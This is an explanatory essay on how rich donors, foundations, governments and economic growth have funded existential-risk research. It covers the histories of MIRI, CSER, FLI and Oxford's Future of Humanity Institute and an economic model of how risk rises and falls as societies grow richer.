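# How economic conditions and philanthropic funding shape existential-risk research

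## What existential-risk research is and how it is paid for

Existential-risk research is the study of events that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and of ways to prevent them. Its subjects include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, artificial intelligence (AI), extreme climate change, asteroid impacts and very large volcanic eruptions. Physicists whose discoveries led to the atomic bomb voiced such worries long before the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the subject in 2002. Over the following decade or so, Oxford, Cambridge and a handful of independent charities set up institutes to study it. Much of the money has come from a small number of very rich people, most of them in the United States and Britain. It is unclear how far the research depends on them, and whether the world would be in more danger without the research.

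### Two kinds of risk, and the capacity to study them

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. An engineered virus that killed everyone would be a clear example. A *global catastrophic risk* is a risk of very large worldwide harm, whether or not humanity could recover, so every existential risk is also a global catastrophic risk. In *Working together to face humanity’s greatest threats*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh say the key difference is that humanity could not recover from an existential catastrophe.

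Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, collect three thresholds for a global catastrophe from the literature: 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of economic loss; the loss of a tenth of the world's population; and the loss of a quarter of it along with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. They call the first two arbitrary, though widely used. The choice of threshold affects which events count. Covid-19 killed between 7 and 20 million people, which on the upper estimate meets the 10-million-death threshold but is far below a tenth of humanity. Even the 1918 influenza, at its highest estimate of 100 million deaths, killed 5.4% of the people then alive. A nuclear war could do far worse if burning cities sent enough soot into the stratosphere to block sunlight and cause famine, but it might still leave survivors who could rebuild.

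Funding records rarely separate existential risks from less severe ones. For example, a laboratory that learns to detect new viruses early helps protect against both ordinary pandemics and those that could cause human extinction, but funders record its grant as a single item.

*Research capacity* means the trained people, institutions, data and working relationships that let a field keep producing work. For example, staff at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge organised a conference on catastrophic risk. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledge a grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation that paid for the conference and several of the resulting papers. The papers are the output of the centre's research capacity, which includes the staff who can run such a meeting and their contacts among ecologists, lawyers and planners. That capacity also extends to Parliament,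 where contributors launched an all-party group on future generations in January 2018.

### Who pays, and for what

Money reaches the field through five main channels.

*Individuals* give directly, through advisers or through pooled funds, and they can move quickly on people with no track record. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that in August 2023 four people with authority to direct grants on its online funding platform gave $143,000 to Timaeus, a new AI-safety group. Timaeus grew and later merged with Resolution, an organisation that won a $160 million foundation grant. Manifund chose this success to raise money for its programme, so the example shows what a small early gift can lead to, but not how often that happens.

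*Foundations* employ staff to find and investigate projects. They fund fellowships, the running costs of specialised charities and, increasingly, new institutions. The largest in this field is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Its grants range from $12,000 to $160 million, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Other foundations prefer academic projects with a fixed scope. Schmidt Sciences, for example, gave 27 such projects a total of $10 million in its first AI-safety programme.

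Universities pay professors' salaries out of fees, endowments and public money, and expect teaching in return. A permanent post protects a professor if a donor changes their mind, but the junior researchers who work with the professor seldom have that protection and are usually paid from outside grants.

Governments pay for their own institutes and for research programmes on set topics. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation offer university teams awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on making AI systems more transparent and controllable. Eligibility is often narrow, and only American universities can apply for these awards.

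*Companies* pay their own safety researchers from revenue and investors' capital. These researchers work on questions their employer has approved, using models and computing power that outsiders rarely get. Some companies also support outside researchers in kind. In October 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA committed computing time that it valued at $250 million over five years to British research on AI safety and security.

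Government, philanthropic and corporate funding can overlap. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Schmidt Sciences, Microsoft, and the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic.

The recipient of a *restricted* grant may spend it only on a stated purpose. An *unrestricted* grant, which funders often call general or core support, can also cover rent, salaries or a change of plan. For example, Coefficient Giving gave the training charity BlueDot Impact $25.6 million in general support over three years in a 2025 grant. But a grant labelled "core support" can still be for a specific purpose. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page lists a twelve-month grant of $300,000 in 2025 for a series of meetings between leading scientists, and another twelve-month grant of $150,000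 in 2026 for "core support" of the same meetings.

*Runway* is the number of months an organisation can operate on the money it already holds. A charity with $1.2 million in the bank and costs of $100,000 a month has a year of runway if it can spend the money freely, but only six months of ordinary salaries and rent if half is restricted to a conference. Outsiders seldom have the figures to work this out. *We’re building grantmaking.ai*, written by the founders of a funding database, complains that nobody can tell a fully funded project from one that needs $30,000 to survive another quarter.

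*Replacement funding* is the money other donors supply when one donor stops. If a donor withdraws $1 million and others put in $700,000, the field has lost $300,000. Timing also matters, because staff will already have left if the replacement money arrives after a project's funds run out. The Long-Term Future Fund gave about $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024, mostly in small grants to individuals. It gave only $1.2 million in 2025 and closed in August 2026. BlueDot made about $9 million of small grants in the first ten months of 2026, but almost none in 2025. Over the two years, much of the lost money was replaced, but too late for projects that ran out of funds in 2025.

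Donors can also make lost funding harder to replace by making their gifts conditional on other people's. When a new grant round called Lightcone Commons started in July 2026, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, offered $10 million on condition that others gave $10 million too. Under terms like those, when one funder withdraws, a second funder's money can be lost as well.

### How large the field is

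No one has a reliable total for existential-risk research funding. The best figures cover philanthropic money for AI safety. Funding from the thirteen funders in Manifund's table of 1 November 2026 adds up to about $566 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected for 2026.

The 2025 sum is more reliable, since most of it comes from published grant lists. It counts some dollars twice, because funders sometimes give to one another. It also depends on which of the largest funder's programmes are included. Manifund counts $409 million from Coefficient Giving, while Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. The same post reports $65 million for biosecurity in 2025. Adding that to Manifund's table brings recorded philanthropy for AI and biological risk to roughly $630 million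 for the year.

The 2026 figure needs more caution. About $650 million of it comes from four funders' targets or from Manifund's estimates. One of the four, the OpenAI Foundation, had published no list of its AI grants by 1 November. Another, the Swiss charity Macroscopic, set a ceiling of $100 million that also covers animal welfare. The figure also includes commitments that span several years. Coefficient Giving counts toward its 2026 total more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years and $68 million for the data group Epoch AI over three. Research organisations will therefore spend much of this money in 2027 and later. Philanthropic commitments have grown very fast, but the amount of research may not have tripled.

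These totals leave out governments' own institutes, companies' research staff, ordinary university salaries and nearly everything on nuclear war, volcanoes and asteroids. Donors who fund the field as a whole seem to give little to those last three risks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Tallinn's money, gave about $34 million in 2025. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), 86% went to AI and 7% to biological risk, which leaves about $2.4 million for everything else. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, but that figure covers all its causes, including global health.

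Headcounts are even rougher. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, in *How many people are working directly on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023), estimated 400 full-time workers worldwide, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000. The field has grown since, and Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the charity, puts the number working on misalignment (AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend) in the thousands rather than the tens of thousands. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports a rough estimate from Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) that 373 of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI work on safety. That is about 3.4%, but the figure is imprecise because the companies share no definition of a safety job. A fair guess for 2026 is that a few thousand people work on AI risk. There is no count for the other risks,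 partly because, as Sundaram and Mani point out, very few institutions describe their work as "existential risk".

Publication data are cruder but cover every risk. Sundaram and Mani found 455 documents on "existential risk" and 131 on "global catastrophic risk" in the Scopus database up to 2024. Authors in the United States and Britain account for 64.8% of the literature, and authors in Africa for 1.1%. The search covered only English-language work and missed the reports and forum posts where much of the field's work appears, so it overstates the Anglophone share by an unknown amount.

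### The dependence claim

People who worry about the field's finances often have an argument in mind that runs from private fortunes to public danger. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. Donors pay for the research out of *surplus wealth*, meaning wealth they do not need for consumption or ordinary obligations and can give away.
2. That wealth belongs to few donors, and its value rises and falls with rich economies.
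3. When the money stops, the field loses capacity that other funders do not replace and that is slow to rebuild.
4. Losing that capacity makes catastrophe more likely.

The full conclusion needs all four. Research costs money, but a ministry, a university, a company or several thousand small donors could provide it. To show that the field needs *rich* donors, one has to show that these other funders would not pay for the same work. That is harder for some topics than for others. Public-health agencies already fund a good deal of work on epidemics, but hardly any agency has a budget for studying how a pandemic might cause human extinction. Private donors are likely to matter most for questions of that sort.

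Budgets can largely settle whether gifts, taxes or company revenue pay for most existential-risk research. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), which draws on a dataset of 323 events in the field's history, concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. The largest public items it lists are $159 million through the UK AI Security Institute, $74 million through the British research agency ARIA and $36.5 million from Canada. But the comparison includes only grants it could itemise. Its total for all funders from 2024 to mid-2026 is about $335 million, less than Coefficient Giving alone says it committed in 2025, so government money probably has not overtaken philanthropy. A field funded by taxes would not depend on donors, but it would still be exposed to recessions, because tax revenue falls in them too.

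The second step combines two claims, that a few people supply most of the money and that giving follows the economy, and either can be true without the other. Grant records can test the first claim. Testing the second requires comparing giving with share prices and national income over several downturns. Funding can be concentrated yet fairly steady if it comes from one billionaire who keeps five years of grants in cash, and it can be volatile even with a thousand donors if they are all technology workers giving away company shares. Funds with many contributors would be evidence against concentration, and a few exist. The Astralis Foundation in Britain, for example, pools money from more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant.

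The best tests of the third step are cases where a large donor stopped giving without warning. Closures, researchers leaving for other careers and a slow recovery in staff numbers would each support it. Other funders stepping in before organisations ran out of money, or researchers continuing their work elsewhere, would count against it. Coefficient Giving argues that money now is worth more than money in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan. This fits the idea that capacity is slow to rebuild, although the argument is about expansion and comes from a funder that wants to expand quickly. In the same post, Coefficient Giving describes having more promising projects than people to work on them. Where people are scarcer than money, a modest funding cut may reduce research less than the dollar figure suggests, and losing experienced staff may reduce it more.

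The fourth step is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe the catastrophes that research prevented. Estimates of the underlying risks are also uncertain. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 6, and critics reply that such numbers are subjective. Sundaram and Mani compare his estimate of 1 in 10,000 for volcanoes with another of up to 1 in 6 for an eruption large enough to threaten civilisation, but these estimates are for different events, since civilisation might recover from such an eruption. A more modest but feasible test is whether research changed a laboratory rule, a treaty provision or a company's decision that would not have changed otherwise. If government or company scientists would have reached the same finding anyway, losing the donor-funded work would add little risk. If the work spread dangerous knowledge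 or sped up a dangerous technology, losing it could even lower the risk.

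## The fortunes behind the first research organisations

The earliest work on catastrophic risk does not fit the first step of the dependence claim, that donors pay for the research out of surplus wealth. In June 1945, scientists on the US government's payroll at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory wrote the Franck Report, which warned the government of a nuclear arms race. That December some of their colleagues started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which relied on subscriptions, modest gifts and much volunteer work. The following year Albert Einstein chaired a committee that asked the public for money to explain the danger. The movement could start without a rich patron because universities and laboratories already employed the people who understood the weapons.

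In 1957 the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, his birthplace. The conferences that followed gave Soviet and Western physicists an unofficial way to discuss arms control. Eaton's money probably mattered, because governments could hardly have sponsored a meeting that neither side controlled. But it paid for travel and hospitality, not for the scientists' expertise, which governments had funded long before.

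The state paid for nearly all the work on asteroids. In 1998, four years after a comet struck Jupiter, NASA undertook to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide within a decade, a goal it met a few years late. In 2005 Congress set a harder target, 90% of those wider than 140 metres by 2020, which NASA missed badly. Public funding was slow to arrive and small for years. NASA's inspector general reported in 2014 that the programme's annual budget had risen from $4 million in 2009 to $40 million. Private fundraising was less successful. The B612 Foundation, a charity co-founded by two astronauts, announced in 2012 that donors would pay for an asteroid-hunting space telescope costing about $450 million. It never raised the money, and NASA has since taken on a telescope with much the same purpose.

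Research on a threat to humanity can proceed without new private fortunes, and this is easier when the subject already has a profession and an agency. An asteroid survey has telescopes and a catalogue, and can measure its progress by the percentage of asteroids found. NASA was the obvious body to run it. In 2000, neither the risk from superintelligent AI nor human extinction as a general subject had an established profession or agency.

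### Internet money and the first AI-risk charity

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The Atkinses supplied the first funding. *Singularity Institute* (2011), a blog's copy of an old encyclopedia entry, calls them internet entrepreneurs. Their money may have come from the dot-com boom, which fits the founding date, but the evidence is weak. At first the institute operated mainly over the internet, so it probably needed little money beyond Yudkowsky's living costs.

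Bigger donors came from the next wave of internet companies. Peter Thiel co-founded the payments company PayPal, and his foundation had given the institute $1.6 million by 2018. Jaan Tallinn co-founded Skype in 2003 and sold his shares after eBay bought it two years later. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* describes how he found one of Yudkowsky's essays in 2007, spent most of a year reading the rest, and met him for four hours in a Californian café. Tallinn then wrote a cheque for $5,000, and by 2018 he had given more than $600,000.

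In the winter of 2010–11 Tallinn and Edwin Evans, who ran a mobile-app start-up called Quinly, offered to match other people's gifts dollar for dollar until 20 January, up to a total of $125,000. Anissimov's *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010) lists what the institute was doing with its income. It had up to four resident researchers, compared with three the year before, and visiting fellows who stayed for two or three months. It had just held a conference for more than 600 people, and the first draft of a book on rationality was complete.

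Readers of the forum LessWrong reported their gifts in the comments below the announcement. One sent a cheque for $13,200. Another gave $2,700, their entire bank balance, and then gave another $850. A student gave $100. Early in the drive, one reader estimated that gifts reported in the comments made up about $6,700 of the $8,500 raised by then. The institute announced in January that it had met the target, bringing the total to $250,000.

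Half of that money came from other donors, some of whom gave out of salaries and savings. Someone who empties a bank account for a charity is not giving away the kind of surplus wealth the dependence claim is about. How many would have given without the match is unknown, and Tallinn and Evans might well have given their half anyway. Still, the drive shows that a small research charity in 2011 could raise a useful part of its budget from at most a few hundred enthusiasts, provided it had a forum where they gathered.

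### Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute

Tallinn said he supported the Californian charity now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) because he had found nobody on his side of the planet who took the risks from AI as seriously. The remark is still on MIRI's website. It was a little unfair to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which was already five years old and studied similar risks, though it was only then making AI a main subject.

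In 2012 Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* credits a donation from him with setting it up, and Popular Science puts his initial contribution at close to $200,000. The money paid for lectures, workshops, publicity and part-time work by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an administrator at the Oxford institute, who spent much of that time applying for grants.

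Tallinn's seed money did not cover a research team, so in January 2013 the founders sought public money from the European Research Council for a five-year programme, "A New Science of Existential Risk". The bid passed the first two rounds and, CSER reported, was highly ranked but unsuccessful. Two more private donors then added to Tallinn's money: Matt Wage, who worked in finance, and Victoria Elenowitz, who ran an investment fund in New York. Their gifts, like his, paid for workshops, outreach and grant-writing. The first postdoctoral researchers arrived in September 2015, nearly three years after the founders had announced the centre.

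If the European panel had ranked the bid slightly higher, Cambridge would have had a research team in 2014 funded mainly by taxpayers, and Tallinn's gift would have covered the cost of writing the application. CSER's *Support us* says none of the centre's work would be possible without donors, but charities generally say this when seeking donations.

Tallinn cared mostly about the risk from AI, but he also paid to start work on other risks. He told Popular Science that the centre's other subjects, which included climate change and nuclear war, were "gateway drugs" that would draw people towards AI.

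The Future of Life Institute (FLI) began in Massachusetts in 2014, with Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark among its founders. In 2015 Elon Musk, whose fortune came from PayPal, Tesla and SpaceX, gave it $10 million, about fifty times what Tallinn had first spent at Cambridge. FLI used the gift to run an open competition, and that July it awarded roughly $7 million to 37 research projects. Many of the winners already had university posts and laboratories, so they could start almost at once, whereas CSER had taken years to hire anyone. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024) calls Musk's donation the first major funding for work on AI safety.

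Most of these donors had made their money in software or the internet within the previous fifteen years. They had sold a company or owned shares they could sell, and had no trustees to persuade. Tallinn later moved part of his wealth into cryptocurrency. Fortune (2020) reports that he gave Faculty AI, a London company, 350 units of Ether in January 2018 and 50 bitcoins in March 2020, together worth about $750,000 when he gave them. His investment company also owned just under 9% of Faculty, so he was giving money to a business he partly owned, which few public funders would allow.

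### The Future of Humanity Institute, 2005 to 2018

The Oxford institute, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), is the best-documented case of the period. It started with James Martin, an entrepreneur who had made his money in information technology and turned to writing about the future. In 2005 he made what was then the largest gift in Oxford's history, over £70 million in total. Nick Bostrom heard of Martin's plans through another philosopher, Julian Savulescu, and put his case to the university's fundraising office. In an institute story that Ough treats as legend, Bostrom sat beside Martin at a dinner for donors.

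Martin's school at Oxford gave Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, less than 2% of the £70 million gift. Most of the sums below come from the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024).

| Funder | When | Amount | Origin of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, first grants | 2006–2012 | £1.3m | James Martin's computing fortune |
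| Oxford Martin School, technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2m | The same school |
| Amlin | 2013–2016 | £0.9m | Revenue of a reinsurance company |
| Private individuals | Before 2016 | £0.76m | A small number of donors |
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.8m | Mostly Elon Musk |
| European Research Council | After 2014 | €2m | European taxpayers |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6m | Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's Facebook fortune |
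| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3m | The same |

These grants add up to about £22 million at the exchange rates of the time. Open Philanthropy supplied roughly two-thirds of that and European taxpayers about 7%. The table leaves out smaller items, including an earlier European Union grant for a project on human enhancement, so the true public share is somewhat higher.

That earlier grant affected what FHI worked on. From 2006 to 2008 the institute had a director and three other salaried researchers, and it owed the European Union reports on the ethics of cognitive enhancement. Sandberg recalls that staff produced the required reports and tried to keep some time for the questions they cared about. They also had to write papers that conventional philosophers would recognise. He quotes a comment from the period that blamed the institute's lack of focus on a shortage of unrestricted funds, which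 had led staff to chase "academic funding pots". Similarly, the contract with Amlin paid for research on whether insurers that rely on the same catastrophe models might fail together. Sandberg found this useful but "not a natural fit", and FHI later passed the work on to others.

The institute was still productive. By July 2007 it had published 40 journal papers and 5 books. In 2008 it held a conference on global catastrophic risk, and Bostrom co-edited a volume of essays that brought together the subject's scattered specialists. In 2009 he began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew until it became *Superintelligence* (2014). The book was a bestseller and FHI's most influential, and it came out before the institute's largest donor had given anything. Going by the grants that Sandberg counts, FHI's income from 2005 to 2016 was a little over £4 million.

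Sources conflict on how much of the money was private. Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* (2024), an article in Oxford's student newspaper, reports that Musk gave FHI £1 million in 2015, but Sandberg puts all individual donations before 2016 at £760,000. Cherwell's figure is most likely the FLI grant, which was worth a little over £1 million and came mostly from Musk's gift. If so, adding Cherwell's figure to the grant would count the same money twice.

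Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) describes academic grants as the bulk of FHI's funding, but Sandberg attributes 60% of the funding from 2005 to 2016 to the Martin School, 20% to Amlin and 20% to private donors. Timing explains part of the gap, because the European and FLI grants came late in that period. Labels may explain the rest, since funding classed as academic grants can include a good deal of private wealth. A grant from the Oxford Martin School is an academic grant, but the money was originally James Martin's. The Leverhulme Trust, which was also funding FHI in 2017, owes its endowment to William Lever, a soap manufacturer who died in 1925.

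Open Philanthropy's first large grant to FHI went more towards financial stability than research. FHI was spending about £1 million a year and had £327,000 in unrestricted funds, enough for about four months. Open Philanthropy gave it £1 million for its reserves, which extended this to about sixteen months. The institute could then hire people without waiting to hear about a grant application, and could keep staff on between grants. The rest of the money paid for junior staff and for Piers Millett, a specialist in biological weapons and pandemics.

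Open Philanthropy also thought extra funds might bring much less than a proportional increase in results, because a large part of FHI's best work came from Bostrom, whose salary was already covered and who gave junior staff little guidance. A year later it committed £13.3 million anyway, which FHI could spend more or less as it liked. This was the largest donation Oxford's philosophy faculty had ever received.

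### Closure with money unspent

For a couple of years the larger grant did what the donor hoped. FHI grew to about 40 staff, set up a two-year scheme for young researchers and paid for doctoral students in subjects from law to zoology. But every new employee needed the approval of the philosophy faculty, which had few administrators and soon lost patience. In 2020 the faculty froze hiring and fundraising, and much of the £13.3 million was never spent.

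By July 2022 FHI had also received over $20 million from Open Philanthropy and nearly $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Future of Humanity Institute*. Jan Kulveit, a researcher at FHI, led a project that forecast the spread of Covid-19. A philanthropic funder offered to pay to expand it to the whole world. The university's rules made the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the money would have paid for outside software engineers, so the expansion did not happen. In another case, staff counted 308 emails between the approval of a small grant and when they could start spending it.

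The freeze shrank FHI gradually, as contracts ran out. The institute employed most people for two or three years at a time because the university made dismissal so hard. Its largest team, on AI governance, left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent organisation. By mid-2022 headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. In January 2023 a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public, and the university suspended him while it investigated. In August it concluded that he did not hold racist views and that his apology was sincere. Late that year the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and Oxford closed the institute on 16 April 2024.

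Oxford has said little about why it closed FHI. A spokesperson told Cherwell that the decision had been difficult and thanked the researchers for an important contribution. The university told Ough that it regularly reviews the best structures for its research and had decided on closure after such a review. Bostrom says officials told him that Oxford lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI and that the email had not influenced the decision. The university has not contradicted him. The chair of the faculty declined to be interviewed.

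The best statement of the university's case therefore comes from people who worked at FHI. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had designed the scheme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter telling Bostrom that he delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Some of the offences were trivial. FHI bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty kept getting the bill. In the final report, Sandberg concedes that the institute invested too little in university politics. The Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional research group under the same faculty, was still open when Ough wrote in late 2024, which suggests that FHI's conduct contributed to its closure.

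Sandberg spent most of his career at FHI and warns that his account is not unbiased, and nearly everyone who spoke to Ough had worked there too. Their view that the faculty meant to stifle the institute is plausible but unproven. The evidence that FHI did not close for lack of money is much stronger. It had a willing donor and unspent funds, and Oxford gave Bostrom an administrative reason for the closure. Another £10 million would probably not have kept the institute open inside the philosophy faculty.

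Generous funding may have made the quarrel worse. Academic grants had forced FHI to publish the kind of work that philosophers respect. Ough observes that the mismatch with the faculty grew as the institute attracted money with fewer obligations attached. FHI also became larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its staff were not philosophers. With less money, the institute might have stayed small and conventional enough for the faculty to tolerate, but it might also have done less of the work that made it valuable.

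Much of the work continued elsewhere. The AI governance team prospered as the Centre for the Governance of AI. Toby Ord moved to the Oxford Martin School, founded with James Martin's money, and other former staff went to AI companies, think tanks and start-ups. Oxford lost the institute and the working relationships inside it, but most of the people stayed in the field.

### Who else could have paid

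Researchers asked for public money at least three times, and the results suggest what would have happened between 2000 and 2015 without Martin, Tallinn and Musk. In 2006 FHI got European funds to study human enhancement and had to spend much of its time on that. In 2013 CSER applied for money to study existential risk itself and narrowly failed. After *Superintelligence* had become a bestseller, the same research council gave FHI €2 million for a project on uncertainty and precaution. Public funders were probably becoming more willing to support the subject, but some years later than private ones and partly because privately funded work had made it respectable.

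Private money seems to have been the faster route for the university centres, perhaps by about five years. For work like Yudkowsky's at the Singularity Institute, private gifts were close to necessary. The institute had no university behind it and its main researcher had no degree, so a public research council would almost certainly have turned it away in 2000. Small donors might have kept Yudkowsky writing, but they probably would not have paid for a staff.

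The first research organisations did not need very large fortunes. CSER started on less than $200,000, which thousands of well-paid professionals could afford to give, and the cost of FHI's first eleven years would have been a small item in any national research budget. Governments had the money but did not offer it. Sandberg explains that academic funders like prestige, a track record, a clear target and an obvious discipline, and that FHI began with none of these. Martin and Tallinn mattered because they could decide alone to back such a project.

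The money was also never enough by itself. Tallinn's gift gave Cambridge a centre almost three years before the centre had researchers, and Open Philanthropy's largest grant went to an institute whose host soon stopped it from hiring. Step 1 of the dependence claim holds for the founding of these organisations, but in a weaker form than its supporters usually claim. The research needed both a few people who could give money away on their own judgement and somewhere that would let the researchers work.

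## Whether societies buy more safety as they grow richer

Governments could easily have afforded to fund the first existential-risk institutes, but they mostly left this to a few rich donors. Some economists expect this to change as countries grow richer, because they consider safety from catastrophe a *luxury good*, meaning that spending on it rises faster than income. For example, foreign holidays are a luxury good for a household that triples its spending on them when its income doubles.

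If safety is a luxury, governments may eventually pay for much of what donors pay for now, and the first step of the dependence claim would describe only an early stage. But spending on a luxury tends to fall faster than income in a slump, so a field funded this way would be exposed to recessions even if it had no billionaire donors.

### What a year of life is worth

Economists value a year of life by asking how much consumption a person would give up for a small cut in the risk of losing it. The answer depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. One example is the utility function u(c) = 1 − 1/c, where c is a year's consumption. A person with c = 1 would find life no better than death. Utility is 0.5 at c = 2 and 0.9 at c = 10, and it never reaches 1, however rich the person becomes.

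At consumption c, one more unit of consumption adds about 1/c² to utility. Dividing the utility of being alive for a year by that amount gives the value of the year in consumption, which is c² − c units, or c − 1 years' worth. A year of life is worth one year of consumption at c = 2 and nine at c = 10. To avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing the year, the poorer person would give up about 0.1% of their consumption and the richer one about 0.9%. The richer person would therefore pay 45 times as much, with only five times the consumption.

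A richer person gets little from another unit of consumption and would lose a better life by dying, so this calculation does not require generosity or concern for future generations.

The strength of the effect depends on a number that economists write as γ (gamma). When consumption doubles, the value of one more unit is divided by 2^γ. In the example above, γ is 2, so doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra unit to a quarter. The table gives the value of a year of life, in years of consumption, for γ = 2 and two lower values.

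| Consumption | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 9 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 4.6 | 99 |

With γ = 0.5, a year of life is never worth more than two years of consumption, however rich people become, but there is no such limit with γ = 2.

### How risk can rise and then fall

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) build this effect into a model of the whole world in *Existential Risk and Growth*. Philip Trammell is an economist at Oxford, and Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote the first version of the paper at Columbia University. Some donors to existential-risk research, including Open Philanthropy, supported the work.

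In the model, technology sets the most that the world could consume, A, which grows by a constant percentage each year. A single imaginary planner decides what share of it, x, people actually consume. The rest goes on safety. That can mean money for detecting pandemics, or output the world forgoes because the planner has banned a dangerous way of producing it. The *hazard rate*, the chance per year of an existential catastrophe of human making, is

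hazard = k × A^α × x^β

where k is a constant. In the paper's simulation, α (alpha) is 1 and β (beta) is 2. Doubling technology then doubles the hazard if x stays the same, and halving x cuts the hazard to a quarter. Suppose technology doubles but people keep their old level of consumption and put all the new output into safety. A doubles and x halves, so the hazard halves. This works whenever β is greater than α, which the model assumes.

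At first the planner spends nothing on safety, and the hazard rises with technology. People are poor enough to value extra consumption highly, and the future that safety would protect is worth comparatively little. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, until giving up some consumption for safety becomes worthwhile. From then on the planner withholds a growing share of output, and the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall a *Kuznets curve*, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed one for income inequality. Others have since found similar curves in models of pollution.

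After the turning point, the planner balances two quantities: what people would gain from a 1% rise in consumption, and the expected loss from the extra hazard that this would bring. With u(c) = 1 − 1/c and β = 2, the balance gives

hazard = 1 / (2 × v × c)

where v is the value of the future. Utility never exceeds 1, so at a discount rate of 2% a year even an endless future is worth at most 50. Once v is close to that limit, the planner halves the hazard each time consumption doubles.

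The simulation uses γ = 1.5 and growth of 2% a year. In the long run, the share of output that people consume falls by 1.2% a year and the hazard by 0.4%, while consumption still grows by 0.8%. If the simulation starts in 1949, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and peaks around 2049 at nearly 0.18%. Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65%. These figures are not forecasts, since Trammell and Aschenbrenner took today's hazard from a well-known review of climate economics and chose other inputs partly to put the peak around 2049, so that the curve would be easy to see.

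The planner spends nothing on safety at first, which is also unrealistic, since the world already spends something while the risk may still be rising. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this and point out that a small change to the formula would allow early spending without altering the long-run result.

### The condition for long-run survival

For humanity to have any chance of surviving indefinitely, the hazard has to keep falling, and fast enough that its total over all future years is finite. Even at a constant 0.1% a year, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 5,000. If the hazard started at 0.1% and fell by 0.4% of its value each year, the total would be 0.25 and the chance of surviving indefinitely about 78%.

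In the model, given that β is greater than α and technology keeps growing at a constant rate, survival is possible if and only if γ is greater than 1. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles above zero because the value of life stops rising relative to consumption. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls towards zero, but too slowly for its total over time to be finite.

Evidence on γ is fairly encouraging. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics and note that economists commonly use values up to 2. Those estimates come from ordinary economic choices, such as how much people save and work, so it is doubtful that they apply to human extinction.

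There is much less evidence that β is greater than α. If β is not greater than α, the planner can keep reducing the hazard only by driving consumption towards zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as another way of destroying civilisation. Testing this assumption requires knowing how much a given amount of safety spending lowers the risk. Gan (2026) observes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured this for AI safety research.

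Growth also has to continue, because if technology stopped advancing, the risk of catastrophe would stay above zero and one would eventually happen. Researchers dispute whether slower growth would at least give safety work more time.

The planner in this model can discount the future heavily. Doubling technology affects safety policy about as much as halving that discount rate. A rich society with an ordinary concern for its own survival might therefore act much like a poorer one that cared deeply about future generations. Today's donors often care about future generations, and the model suggests that their concern could become less necessary as societies grow richer.

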